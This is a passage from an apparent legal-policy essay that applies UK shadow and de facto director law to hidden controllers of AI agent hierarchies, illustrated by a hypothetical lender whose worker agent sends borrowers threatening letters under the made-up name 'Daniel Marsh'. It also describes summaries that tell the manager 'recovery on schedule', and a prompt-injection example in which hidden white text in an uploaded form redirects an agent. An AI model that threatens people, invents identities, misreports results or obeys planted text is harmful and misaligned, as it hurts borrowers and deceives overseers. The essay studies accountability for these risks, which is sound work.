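# Holding hidden controllers of AI agents to account: what company law offers and where it fails

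## Agent hierarchies and the problem of the hidden controller

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or running code, towards a goal someone has given it. Agents can work in hierarchies, much as staff do in a firm. One agent, the orchestrator, splits a task, gives the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Such a hierarchy may contain a hidden controller, which is a person, organisation or agent that directs others while its role is unknown to them, to outsiders or to both.

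Company law has had to deal with a similar problem for more than a century, because the people named in a company's papers are not always the people who run it. Legislators and courts have developed tests, registers and liabilities to reach those who do. How much of this would work for AI agents depends on how agent hierarchies are organised and on which participants can see which others.

### A lender, an orchestrator and four worker agents

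A hypothetical lender has 1,000 overdue accounts. A manager gives the lender's agent system the goal of recovering £300,000 by the end of the month. The orchestrator divides the accounts among four worker agents, 250 each, and tells them to write to the borrowers and arrange repayment. Three of the workers send ordinary reminders. The fourth tells its borrowers that officers will come to their homes within 48 hours and that their employers will hear about the debt. Nobody at the lender wrote these threats. Each letter is signed only "Daniel Marsh", a name the worker agent made up, and mentions no company, manager or AI. A borrower who owes money to several lenders could not be sure which one sent it.

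The manager is the user, the person who gives the running system its task. The lender is the operator, because it set up and configured the system and holds the account under which it runs. It is also the principal, the party on whose behalf the agents act. Another company, the developer, built and trained the model on which the agents run. Real arrangements can be less clear. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes suppliers that sell agents as a service, often with their own engineers tailoring the agent from inside the customer's organisation. If the lender had bought its system that way, someone would have to establish how much of the set-up was the supplier's work.

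### How a task moves down and results move up

A single agent runs in a loop. The language model plans a step, the software around it turns the plan into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. Tools extend what the agent can do. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent can call outside software to query a search engine, read an organisation's private data or use someone's credentials to carry out a financial transaction. The worker agents in the debt case need one tool to access the customer records and another to send letters.

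Orchestration adds a second loop on top of the first. *E³-Orch* (2026), a paper on orchestration with reinforcement learning, describes how it works. The orchestrator has a pool of workers and a profile of each one's capabilities, running cost and tools. Given a request, it proposes an intermediate objective, breaks that objective into subtasks, notes which subtasks depend on which, and assigns each one to a worker. Independent subtasks run at the same time. The orchestrator then combines the results and either starts another round or returns an answer.

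That last step matters for the lender because the orchestrator receives results as a report on the objective, which was to collect money. If threats bring in payments faster than reminders, the orchestrator has reason to give the fourth worker more accounts in the next round, even if no one has decided that threats are acceptable.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a task means assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. The delegation chain is the sequence of parties through which an order passes, here from manager to orchestrator to worker. They borrow from management theory the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. In present AI systems, they argue, safety training and system instructions set the limits of that zone, and a model complies with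 whatever falls inside them. The longer the chain, the further a small mismatch of intent can travel before anything stops it. "Recover £300,000" is a harmless instruction, and "prioritise prompt payment" and "be firm with accounts over 90 days" probably are too, but harm appears at the end of the chain, and only there.

The last party in a chain of delegation may also be a human. Tomašev and colleagues include delegation from an AI agent to a person among the cases to plan for, and cite ride-hailing platforms, where software already allocates work to drivers and sets their performance measures.

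Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that deliberate coordination among several agents was still rare in mid-2026. The exception was coding, where commercial agents start worker agents to handle subtasks in parallel. Agents that deal with customers mostly had narrow jobs. Where a system had several parts, one agent typically handed the whole query to the next, and only one was active at a time. The debt case is therefore somewhat ahead of ordinary practice in lending, but existing technology makes it possible.

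Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, reports a much larger number, a 327% rise in multi-agent use over four months of 2025, according to Digitalisation World's *Enterprise AI*. iStart's *AI agents are booming, deployments are not* criticises the Databricks report for giving mostly percentages. Without a stated base, multi-agent use could have risen fourfold and still be rare.

### What each party sees

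The best public description of what an orchestrator and its workers pass to each other is in the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, though other products may work differently. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, the main agent often starts worker agents ("subagents") without the user asking for them.

According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a worker starts with its own system prompt (the standing instructions that define its role), the task as the main agent phrased it, any shared project instructions, and descriptions of its tools. It does not normally receive the main agent's system prompt, its conversation or the results of its earlier actions. An exception is a "fork", a worker that begins with a copy of the whole conversation. An ordinary worker at the lender would have a list of 250 borrowers and an instruction to write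 to them, but it would not have the manager's own words unless the orchestrator had passed them on.

Information passing upwards is just as limited. Only the worker's final message returns to the main agent, which may summarise it again before answering the user. At the lender, 250 threatening letters might be reported to the main agent as "250 letters sent, 90 replies" and to the manager as "recovery on schedule". According to Anthropic, ordinary subagents also cannot talk to one another, although a separate arrangement called agent teams allows it. So the three polite workers might not know that the fourth was sending threats.

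The operator is in the best position to see the whole hierarchy. In Anthropic's system, every message from inside a worker carries an identifier for the call that started that worker. The operator can use these identifiers to trace a letter back to the instruction that preceded it, but only if it has stored the messages.

The developer does not see everything, even though its model produces every word. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company has limited visibility into the systems its customers build, and no reliable way to group separate requests to its models into one session of work. Anthropic could not tell, for instance, whether financial trades that its model ordered had gone through. By contrast, it can follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, its own product. If the lender had built its own system on the developer's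 model, the developer would see separate requests about overdue accounts, but could not reliably tell whether they belonged to one campaign or whether anyone had posted the letters.

The borrower sees a letter from Daniel Marsh.

### Three kinds of concealment

These gaps add up to three different kinds of concealment, and they call for different remedies.

**Worker agents may not know that an orchestrator exists.** An agent can take account only of what is in its training and its input, so it cannot detect a controller that leaves no trace in the input. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, writes that in most deployed systems neither the worker agents nor the end users typically know of the orchestrator, which filters, edits and redistributes messages without identifying itself. Fukui regards this as a deliberate design choice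 that simplifies the product and leaves the workers undisturbed. Fukui gives no evidence for the claim about most deployed systems, and the Claude Code documentation supports only a weaker one. A worker there does not receive the orchestrator's conversation, but it may still have some sign that something above it assigned the task. Even so, a worker with so little context would struggle to check whether an order was properly authorised. Fukui also ran an experiment on whether hiding the orchestrator changes how agents behave.

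**Outsiders may not know which operator is behind an agent.** The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whom Kolt quotes, warns that there is no framework for identifying what agents are, "who set them up", or how and on what authority to turn them off. He compares them to space junk, satellites that someone put into orbit and forgot. Attribution, which means tracing an observed action to the party behind it, is hardest where agents meet on the open internet. Reid and colleagues note that no common authority vouches for anyone there and that the sensible starting point is distrust. They also observe that private consumers' agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services, so a business may know as little about who is writing to it as the borrower does.

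**Users may not see how the developer has shaped an agent's choices.** The manager at the lender sees a box for typing a goal, but training has already influenced how the model interprets a word like "recover", how forcefully it pursues the goal and what it refuses to write. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers exert "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over an agent even while it purports to act for its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use "shadow principals" more broadly, to cover platform providers and advertisers as well as developers. *AI Agents are not ready* adds the companies that host models and those that build applications on them. It concludes that the involvement of so many parties breaks up the two-party relationship, one principal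 and one agent in the legal sense, that American agency law presupposes.

Lee's phrase sounds like the company-law term "shadow director", but the developer's position differs from that of someone who gives secret orders. The developer in the debt case has probably never heard of the lender's 1,000 accounts. Its influence came earlier, is general, and reaches every other customer of the same model, so calling it control may stretch the meaning of the word.

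None of the three requires bad intent. An engineer who leaves the orchestrator out of a worker's instructions may only be saving space. Who can end the concealment also varies. The lender could add a sentence to its workers' instructions saying who directs them, and could just as easily require its own name on every letter. It could not tell the manager how training shaped the model, because only the developer has that information.

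### Companies, directors and people without office

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own it. It can hold property, sign contracts, owe money and face a lawsuit in its own name. The leading English case is *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, had turned his business into a company in which he held all but six of the shares. When it failed, the House of Lords held that its debts belonged to the company and that Salomon did not have to pay them himself. The people behind a company therefore usually have some protection from its liabilities.

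A company cannot think or act by itself, so the law requires it to have directors. Usually the shareholders appoint the directors, and the directors manage the business. In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 sets out directors' general duties, which include keeping within their powers, exercising independent judgment, taking reasonable care and avoiding conflicts of interest. They owe these duties to the company, and generally not to individual shareholders or customers. Anyone who accepts the power to run the company therefore also accepts these duties, and a public register shows who has done so.

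The person who controls a company may not be one of its appointed directors. A founder may resign and go on telling the new directors what to do. A majority shareholder or parent company may send instructions that the board never questions. Someone whom a court has barred from being a director may install a relative and still run the business. UK law has two main categories for such people. A shadow director is someone on whose instructions the appointed directors are accustomed to act, and a de facto director is someone who does a director's work without a valid appointment. Both categories depend on what people actually did rather than on their formal position.

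### Who should answer for the letters

An AI agent is not a legal person in UK law, so neither Daniel Marsh nor the orchestrator can pay compensation. Reid and colleagues argue that dismissal and liability deter human employees but not agents, and conclude that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for what it does. An account of what happened should include the orchestrator and the workers, but the parties who might have to answer for it are the manager, the lender, the developer and, if there was one, the supplier.

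Choosing among them takes evidence about where the threat entered the chain.

| Possible source of the threat | Evidence that would show it | Who is likely to hold it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The manager asked for pressure, or saw the letters and let them continue | The goal as typed, later messages, a record of who opened the letters | The lender |
| The lender set up the system to maximise recovery, with no limits on tone and no human check | System prompts, tool permissions, approval settings | The lender or its supplier |
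| The orchestrator added pressure when it split the task | The text of the task it sent to each of the four workers | The lender, if it kept the messages |
| The fourth worker wrote threats on a neutral instruction | That worker's own record, set beside the other three | The lender, if it kept the messages |
| The developer's training made threats a likely response to a recovery target | Repeated runs of the same model on the same instructions; training records | Anyone with access to the model can do the runs; the developer holds the records |

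Comparing the instructions given to the four workers is especially useful. If the fourth received a harsher instruction than the others, suspicion falls on the orchestrator and on whatever the manager told it. If all four received the same text, something else must have contributed to the difference, perhaps the accounts or the model, since language models can respond differently to small changes in wording and behave inconsistently from one run to the next. That would not clear the lender, which chose to let such a system write to the public without anyone reading the letters first.

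The lender holds nearly everything in the right-hand column and has the most reason not to keep it. The borrower has only one letter and a false name, and must find the lender before asking for the rest.

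## How company law identifies a controller who holds no office

When a company fails, its creditors may find that the appointed directors only did what someone else told them. The claimant, often the liquidator who winds the company up, can try to prove that this other person was a shadow director, a de facto director or both. If the claim succeeds, English courts can treat that person as a director for many purposes.

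### The wording of section 251

Under section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a shadow director is a person whose "directions or instructions" a company's directors are "accustomed to act" on. *Duties owed by shadow directors* (Witney, 2016) traces this definition to a 1917 statute. Judges have argued over almost every word of the definition.

The "person" may be a human being or a company but not, as the law stands, an AI system. The choice between human and company matters when orders come from another company's boardroom, as was alleged in *Re Hydrodam (Corby) Ltd* (1994). Hydrodam had two directors, both Channel Islands companies, and its ultimate parent was Eagle Trust plc. Mr Justice Millett took the view that if Eagle Trust's board had been instructing Hydrodam's directors, the shadow director was Eagle Trust and not the individuals on its board. The passage appears in the UK Supreme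 Court's decision in *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010), where it mattered a great deal.

A shadow director must control "the directors", which means more than one of them. In *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others* (2004), Mr Justice Hart required proof about "all the directors, or at least a consistent majority of them". Someone who controls only two of five directors is therefore not a shadow director, however much those two get done. In a 2013–14 government consultation, the Law Society and others tentatively suggested that control of a single director might be enough. Witney records that even supporters of the idea worried about its effect on joint ventures and private equity, and the government dropped it.

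"Accustomed to act" requires a habit, so a board that follows one instruction, even a ruinous one, does not make the person who gave it a shadow director. The date the habit began can decide a case. According to Maitland Chambers' *Ultraframe (UK) Ltd v Gary Fielding & Ors (2005)*, the court held that a person becomes a shadow director only once the board has become accustomed to obeying them, and that this does not undo deals they made with the company before then.

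Section 251 also has exceptions, and the best known protects professional advisers. A solicitor does not become a shadow director just because the board always follows her advice. Without this protection, a company in difficulty would struggle to find an adviser, since sensible boards usually follow good advice. The exception covers only advice given in a professional capacity, so it does not protect an accountant who starts choosing which suppliers to pay. In 2015 Parliament added similar exceptions for people who give instructions under a statutory power and for government ministers who issue guidance.

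Parent companies have a narrower exception. Parents routinely set budgets and strategy for their subsidiaries. If that alone gave a parent a director's general duties, the parent would have to put each subsidiary's interests before its own. It might also need shareholder approval for deals with a subsidiary whose only shareholder was the parent. The exception prevents both results and also covers certain contracts between a company and its sole shareholder. It does not cover wrongful trading, the insolvency rule against letting a hopeless company run up more debts. Hydrodam's liquidator was suing under that rule, so Eagle Trust, the parent, could not have relied on the exception.

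### When advice counts as an instruction

Most people who control a board suggest, recommend or express concern rather than give written orders. The leading English authority on such communications is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell and another*, reported in 2001, which arose from disqualification proceedings against John Deverell and Peter Hopkins. The trial judge had set a demanding standard. Vistra's *The Deverell case* recounts that he required the board to have done what it was told and exercised no substantial judgement of its own.

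Lord Justice Morritt, giving the leading judgment on appeal, lowered the standard. He thought Parliament's purpose was to identify people, other than professional advisers, with "real influence" over a company's affairs. That influence need not extend to everything the company does. According to CMS's *Shadow directors*, the decision requires influence over the core activities, and the new interpretation is considerably wider than the trial judge's.

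Morritt then explained that the court decides for itself, on all the evidence, whether a communication was a direction. It does not have to establish what the sender intended or what the board understood, and in most cases proof of the communication and what happened next is enough. The label the parties chose is only one factor. Non-professional advice can count, because advice, direction and instruction are all forms of guidance. So a founder who emails the board "a few thoughts" every week may be giving directions if the board consistently carries them out.

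If the board is accustomed to following someone, that person counts as a controller even if the directors think about each instruction before complying. The same is true if the board makes its own decisions when it receives no advice.

A shadow director may act openly. In *Re Kaytech International plc* (1999), Lord Justice Robert Walker observed that the influence may be concealed, open or a mixture, although Millett had written in *Hydrodam* of a figure who "lurks in the shadows". In *Holland*, as Lord Walker of the UK Supreme Court, he gave the example of a group's chief executive who openly instructs a subsidiary's board without sitting on it. The test therefore also covers people who control a company openly. A claimant has to prove influence, and secrecy matters mainly because it makes evidence of that influence harder to find.

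### Why Apple's pressure on Buzzle was not enough

A supplier that is owed a lot of money can put more pressure on a company than an adviser can. In 2000 six Australian resellers of Apple's products merged to form Buzzle Operations. William Fry's *Shadow Directors* (2012) says that Apple advised on the structure of the merger and on financial systems. Apple supplied stock on credit and took a charge over Buzzle's assets, which gave it a claim on them if Buzzle did not pay. By November Buzzle was insolvent, but it kept trading. Lavan's *The dangers of lurking in the shadows* reports that Apple appointed receivers in March 2001.

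Buzzle's liquidator sued Apple and its finance director, James Likidis, as shadow directors. SmartCompany reported the claim as $57 million. The liquidator alleged that Apple's executives had taken control of Buzzle's board, and that Apple needed the group to keep trading so that the six resellers would not split up again.

The statutory wording and an Australian judge's test both seemed to favour the liquidator's case against Apple. Bright Law's *Could a lender become a shadow director of a debtor?* explains that the Australian Corporations Act refers to a person's "instructions or wishes", and a dominant supplier's wishes are usually easy to guess. Vistra quotes the judge as asking where "the focus of effective decision-making" lies.

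Apple still won, before Justice White in 2010 and in the New South Wales Court of Appeal in 2011. According to Bright Law's *Buzzle shadow director appeal dismissed*, the appeal court said that a person does not become a shadow director just because a board generally heeds their advice. It also said that a bank or other secured creditor has a genuine interest of its own to protect, so it does not become a director just because the board tends to comply for fear of the consequences.

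Both propositions require Apple's wish to have caused what Buzzle's board did, by taking the place of the board's own decision. It is not enough that the board did what Apple wanted. Mondaq's *Not buzzing at shadows* explains that if directors conclude that compliance is in the company's best interests, the decision is theirs. Suppose a supplier refuses to send a retailer more stock until it closes two shops. If the directors close them because the business would fail without stock, they have still made their own decision in the company's interests, even though they had little choice.

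This does not fit easily with *Deverell*, where a board's compliance still counted even if the board had thought about it first. English judges have nevertheless reached similar results for lenders. Witney cites a 1995 case in which it mattered to the judge that the lenders were protecting their own position and had left the board free to refuse their offer. The two lines of cases are compatible if the question is what the board would have done with a bad instruction. On that test, an outsider is a shadow director if the board would have agreed to almost anything, but is only applying pressure if the board weighs each demand and would refuse some. A claimant's most useful evidence is therefore probably an occasion on which the board acted plainly against the company's interests because the outsider wanted it to.

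### Doing a director's work without the appointment

The category of de facto director is older, and its meaning has changed. Lord Collins wrote in *Holland* that for almost 150 years the term meant someone who kept acting as a director although their appointment was defective or had lapsed. In an 1880 case, two men named Coventry and Dixon sat on a board whose members each had to hold 100 shares in the company, but neither held any. The court would not let them escape liability by arguing that they should never have been directors.

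The modern meaning of "de facto director", which can include someone who does a director's job without being appointed, dates from *Re Lo-Line Electric Motors* (1988). After a company's last director fled to the United States, its production manager ran it without being appointed to the board. The judge held that his conduct counted as a director's conduct for the purpose of disqualification.

The courts therefore had to work out what a director's job is. In *Hydrodam*, Millett required proof that a person had carried out functions that only a director could properly perform. Helping to manage the company was not enough if a manager below board level could have done the same. The liquidator's claim against two of Eagle Trust's directors failed because he relied on their collective responsibility for what Eagle Trust did and identified nothing that either of them had done as a director of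 Hydrodam.

Later judges kept Millett's emphasis on function but declined to reduce it to a formula. In a 1998 case, *Tjolle*, Mr Justice Jacob listed factors such as whether the person used the title of director, saw the management accounts and had to make major decisions. He suggested that the overall question was whether they were "part of the corporate governing structure". The woman in that case had the courtesy title of deputy managing director but was not part of that structure. Two years earlier, in *Richborough Furniture*, a consultant had negotiated with creditors and done part of a finance director's work, but the judge did not treat him as a director either. The judge held that someone whose acts might equally belong to another role should have the benefit of the doubt.

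Major shareholders often have several roles at once. Guy Naggar was a large shareholder and a client of Hobart Capital Markets, a joint venture later renamed Smithton. The company sued him over losses connected with two other companies. In the High Court's *Smithton Limited v Naggar* (2013), Mrs Justice Rose had to decide in which capacity he had acted, which she called "hat identification". According to Walker Morris, she concluded that he was neither a de facto nor a shadow director. His involvement went no further than one would expect of a major shareholder and client, and there was no evidence that a majority of the board habitually followed his instructions.

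The Court of Appeal upheld the decision the following year, as Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2014) reports. Lady Justice Arden based a de facto director's liability on an "assumption of responsibility", according to vLex's *Appeal Court Guidance On De Facto Directors*. A person's conduct can be enough to show this, even though the phrase suggests a conscious acceptance. Her judgment also gave later courts a method, which is to establish how the company was supposed to be governed and then look at what the person actually did, whatever their title.

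### Kids Company and the powerful chief executive

The High Court applied that method at length in *Re Keeping Kids Company* (2021). Camila Batmanghelidjh founded the children's charity Kids Company in 1996 and was its chief executive, but she did not sit on its board of trustees, who were its directors in law. After the charity collapsed in August 2015, the Official Receiver, who investigates failed companies, tried to have her and the trustees banned from acting as directors. London News Online reported that he sought a six-year ban for her, longer than for any of the trustees. To succeed against her, he first had to prove that she was a de facto director.

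The Official Receiver relied on Batmanghelidjh's job title and her responsibility for running Kids Company day to day (HCR Law, *Kids Company trustees and chief executive successfully defend Official Receiver's allegations*). At trial, his counsel also pointed to her editorial control over the minutes of board meetings and to the trustees' practice of letting her decide which creditors to pay first when money was short. Counsel argued that, since the board did not usually vote, she had taken part in its decisions as much as any trustee.

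Mrs Justice Falk began with the charity's documents. Its articles gave the board management of the business. Batmanghelidjh's contract made her "directly accountable" to the board, and a financial manual let her approve budgeted spending of up to £20,000. These documents would have counted for little if the board had been a formality, so the judge also looked at how the trustees and their chief executive dealt with each other.

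In April 2012 the finance committee, alarmed by rising costs, wanted to freeze recruitment and cut staff. Batmanghelidjh resisted the cuts, and counsel for the Official Receiver presented this as a chief executive "kicking back" against her board. The judge, Falk, disagreed. Batmanghelidjh had explained what income she expected and why she needed the people, and had accepted the freeze, which lasted until October. The two trustees who met her agreed that nothing more was necessary for the moment. She had persuaded them, which is part of a chief executive's job. Falk took the same view of the budgets that Batmanghelidjh's team drew up, because a person does not become a director by writing a proposal that the board genuinely approves.

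Falk held that Batmanghelidjh was not a de facto director. According to the High Court's press summary, Falk also indicated that she would not have imposed a ban even if Batmanghelidjh had been one. The case against the trustees failed too. The judge found that the charity's way of operating was in part high-risk, but not "unsustainable" as the Official Receiver claimed. A rescue plan would probably have worked if allegations of sexual assault had not become public on the day a government grant arrived. A police investigation later exonerated the charity.

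### How far the two categories overlap

Millett reasoned that a de facto director claims to be a director and a shadow director claims not to be one, so in most and perhaps all cases nobody could be both. As Lord Collins pointed out in *Holland*, this distinction became hard to maintain once courts stopped requiring a de facto director to claim the office and began to look at function instead. Taking major decisions is a sign of a de facto director, and one way to take them is to tell the appointed directors what to do, as a shadow director does.

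*Re Mea Corporation* (2006) concerned two men who, according to Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd*, controlled how three companies used their trading income and which trade creditors the companies paid. That control was enough to make them directors or shadow directors. Mr Justice Lewison saw no conceptual difficulty in one person being both at once.

One person can be both a shadow director and a de facto director, as a recent High Court decision shows. Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On And On Consultants* describes the judgment, which Mr Justice Fancourt gave on 28 August 2026. The company managed residential property for an offshore entrepreneur. Its registered director held the shares as a nominee, supervised building work and signed what he was given. Another man ran the finances, decided which creditors to pay, instructed solicitors, dealt with employment contracts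 and eventually put the company into liquidation. The judge found that this man was a shadow director because the nominee habitually followed his instructions, and a de facto director because he had taken responsibility for the company's affairs. The court had barred the defence for serious failures to disclose documents, so only the judge tested the claimant's witnesses, through his own questions.

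Shadow and de facto directorships still differ in two ways. To prove a shadow directorship, a claimant needs evidence that the board obeyed the person, while a de facto directorship depends on the person's own acts. The duties and penalties are also not identical. Section 212 of the Insolvency Act 1986, which allows a court to order a company's officers to repay money they have misapplied, covers de facto directors but not shadow directors. The most important case on control through an intermediary was therefore argued on de facto directorship alone.

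### HMRC v Holland

Michael Holland and his wife ran a business that handled the tax and paperwork of contractors, most of them in information technology. A company with annual profits of no more than £300,000 paid corporation tax at a lower rate. To stay under that limit, the Hollands spread the contractors over 42 companies, each with about 50 of them as employees and shareholders. All 42 had the same sole director, another company called Paycheck (Directors Services) Ltd, whose own directors were Mr and Mrs Holland.

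Much of the operation was automated. Contractors submitted timesheets, and the software calculated a dividend for each of them. It then produced purported minutes of a directors' meeting, with a copy of Holland's signature "for and on behalf of" Paycheck Directors. This document was the only authority for the payments.

The scheme's designers had missed that tax law would treat Holland as controlling all 42 companies, because he had set up the trusts that held the voting shares, and would add the companies' profits together. On 18 August 2004 a senior barrister advised him that the companies would ultimately lose against HMRC, the tax authority. The companies kept declaring dividends until 13 October without setting money aside for the higher tax. When they collapsed, they owed about £3.5 million in corporation tax, and HMRC was their only creditor.

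HMRC sued under section 212 and so had to prove that Holland was a de facto director of the 42 companies. Nobody seriously disputed that he had taken the decisions. The trial judge held that he was a de facto director, but ordered him to pay only the tax that fell due after the barrister's advice and a few days' grace, roughly £144,000. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the UK Supreme Court upheld the reversal in 2010 by three votes to two.

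Lord Hope, in the majority, agreed that a court must look at what a person did. But Holland had acted only as a director of Paycheck Directors, which was a separate person in law. Lord Hope held that an individual's acts must be attributed to his role as a director of the corporate director so long as he acts entirely within that role. HMRC's counsel had argued that the quality of Holland's acts took him outside that role, because he made all the decisions and carried them out. Lord Hope thought this test would create far too much uncertainty for people who sit on the boards of corporate directors.

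Lord Collins put the objection more broadly. If being the guiding mind behind a corporate director were enough to make someone a de facto director, every company whose sole director was another company would automatically have one. Parliament had allowed such arrangements for decades, and he thought any change should come from Parliament. Lord Saville agreed with both judges.

Lord Walker, dissenting, called the argument from capacity "the most arid formalism". He thought that someone who takes all the important decisions about a company and sees that they are carried out is acting as its director, and may be acting as another company's director at the same time. He distinguished *Hydrodam* because each defendant there had been one of about eight people deciding together, while Holland decided alone. Lord Walker feared that the ruling would make it easier for cautious individuals to shelter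 from creditors behind artificial structures.

The second dissenter, Lord Clarke, imagined that Mrs Holland had been the only director of Paycheck Directors and had paid the dividends without thinking because her husband told her to. Lord Clarke thought Holland would then surely have been a de facto director of the 42 companies, and could not see why it should help him that he held the post himself. On the majority's reasoning it did help, because the court could attribute his acts to his directorship of Paycheck Directors instead.

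Of the nine judges who considered the question in the three courts, six found for Holland. The dissenters gave the more realistic account of who ran the companies. But the majority faced a real difficulty because HMRC did not allege that Paycheck Directors was a sham. It was a lawful company and the appointed director, with legal responsibilities of its own. A shadow-director claim under another section might have met the same obstacle. In *Hydrodam*, Millett had reasoned that directors who give instructions on behalf of their own company make that company, not themselves, the shadow director.

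Parliament had already closed part of the gap with the Companies Act 2006, which requires every company to have at least one human director so that there is always an individual to hold to account. The rule came too late for the events in *Holland*. Fieldfisher's *What is a de facto director?* suggests that the requirement may make shadow directorships easier to find, since the human director may fall into the habit of obeying someone else. The Cavendish case fits that prediction, because the controller lost after working through a human nominee rather than through a company, as Holland had done when he won.

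### The evidence courts use

A claimant seldom has a document in which a board agrees to obey an outsider. Since *Deverell*, claimants have usually compared the outsider's communications with what the company did next. If the company makes one payment two days after an email asks for it, that may be coincidence or good advice, but thirty such instances, with hardly any refusals, form a pattern of compliance.

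Control of payments is particularly strong evidence that someone controls a company, because directors normally decide which creditors to pay when the company cannot pay them all. It counted heavily in *Mea* and *Cavendish*. It was not conclusive in *Kids Company*, where a working board had left the choice to its chief executive.

Minutes can help either side. In Kids Company, the minutes recorded an "extended discussion" of staffing in August 2012, which helped to show that the trustees had made up their own minds. One trustee, Vincent O'Brien, had also kept a handwritten note from before that meeting, in which he warned that the charity would be insolvent if it paid everything it owed. The Official Receiver's side cross-examined him about the note, and he told the court that he regretted keeping it. The judge found the note helpful because it showed that he had identified the problems and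 that the board had then considered them.

Minutes can also be uninformative. In *Holland*, accounting software generated them. In Cavendish there were no board meetings or documented decisions, and the court relied on the nominee and former staff to explain who had been in charge. A company's structure may itself be evidence. Millett remarked in *Hydrodam* that having only two offshore companies as directors might be enough to infer that they were following someone else's directions.

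Lawyers disagree somewhat about how hard it is to prove that someone is a shadow director. Witney considers it "actually quite hard" to become one, and expects this to happen only rarely to people who take good legal advice. He had helped the private equity industry's trade body in its discussions with government about shadow directors, but the cases on lenders support him. In each one that Lewison reviewed in *Ultraframe*, the lender had avoided being held a shadow director. In Mayer Brown's *Appeal Court Guidance On De Facto Directors* (2014), the insolvency lawyer Devi Shah says the test for de facto directors is hard to meet but notes that courts have found shadow directors on a number of occasions. Neither lawyer counts wins and losses, and reported cases would be a poor sample because strong claims often settle.

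The decisions suggest that the people most at risk are those who run small companies directly and decide who gets paid, as the men in *Mea* and Cavendish did. Defendants have done better when they had another recognised role, such as lender, shareholder, chief executive or director of a parent company. The High Court's *Garden House Software Ltd v Marsh and Ors* (2026) is a recent example. The claimant had bought the legal claims of an insolvent UK subsidiary and alleged that non-executive directors of its Hong Kong parent were shadow or de facto directors of the subsidiary. The directors defeated the claim after a three-week trial, according to *Simon Mills and Samuel Lane successfully defend non-executive directors in commercial fraud*, published by their barristers' chambers, Radcliffe Chambers.

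Cost is a further obstacle. The trial in *Ultraframe* lasted 95 days. The Official Receiver investigated Kids Company for almost two years and then fought a ten-week trial, but could not show that its chief executive had been a director, despite having emails, minutes and witnesses.

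## Where the shadow director test fits AI agents and where it fails

Section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 concerns people who control a company's directors. A borrower who wants to know who was behind the Daniel Marsh letters could not use it as it stands, because the lender's worker agents are not directors. But it can serve as a model for a test that replaces "directors" with "worker agents" and defines a controller as a person on whose directions or instructions the worker agents are accustomed to act.

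The lender is an easy case because it set up the system and holds the account. The harder candidates are the manager who typed the goal, the orchestrator that split it up and the developer that trained the model. An outsider could also be a candidate. Suppose one of the fourth worker's borrowers wants to embarrass the lender and uploads a hardship form containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to warn every customer that officers will visit within 48 hours. The fourth worker reads the form with the rest of its records and follows the instruction. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for planting text that an agent should treat as information but follows as an order.

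### Four candidates, element by element

| Candidate | A person in law? | Gave directions or instructions? | Did most of the workers follow? | Had a habit formed? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Manager | Yes | Yes, a goal that the orchestrator passed on in other words | Yes, all four worked towards it | Only if there were earlier campaigns, or if one long campaign is enough |
| Orchestrator | No | Yes, the text of each task | Yes | As for the manager |
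| Developer | Yes, a company | Doubtful: it trained the model but gave no order about these accounts | All four run on its model | Yes, if training counts as instruction |
| Outsider | Yes | Yes, one hidden line | No, only the fourth | No |

The manager comes closest to meeting the test, even though the goal of recovering £300,000 mentioned no threats. Shadow directorship is a status, which a claimant proves from the general pattern of instructions and compliance. Whether the controller did anything wrong is a separate question. In *Re Mea Corporation*, two men were shadow directors because they controlled the companies' income, but according to Maitland Chambers, they were unfit to manage a company because they had harmed creditors. A finding that the manager controlled the workers would likewise not settle who was to blame for the threats.

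The outsider wrote the threat but does not meet two elements of the test, because only one worker obeyed and only once. Such attacks are realistic. Cheong, Hua and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an agent processes all the text it receives in the same way and cannot reliably check who wrote it. They cite cases that Shapira and colleagues documented in 2026. In one, a false display name was enough to obtain administrator access. In another, agents followed hostile instructions in a governance document that outsiders could edit, then attacked other agents and sent unauthorised emails.

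Under company law, a fraudster who tricks a board into a single payment is not a shadow director either, and the law of fraud deals with the case instead. So it is not necessarily a fault that the test misses the outsider. But a claimant who relied on the test alone could prove that the manager was in control and never discover that somebody else wrote the threat.

Requiring control of a majority makes less sense for agents than for boards. A board decides collectively, but the lender's worker agents don't make decisions together. One of them can send 250 threatening letters whatever the other three do, so controlling a single worker ought to be enough to meet the test.

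The exception for professional advice is worth keeping. The lender's solicitor might write a page of rules on lawful debt collection, and the lender might put it into every worker's instructions. If the workers applied the rules in each letter, the solicitor would be one of their controllers unless the test exempted advisers.

### Bell's question about AI systems with real influence

The orchestrator fails the test because it is not a "person". Australian law has the same requirement, which Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, discussed in a lecture at Melbourne Law School in May 2026. *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026) deals with AI systems that advise human boards. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm gave an algorithm called Vital the right to observe its board meetings, but not to vote. In April 2026 Lloyds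 Banking Group announced a boardroom AI tool that executives mainly use to prepare for meetings.

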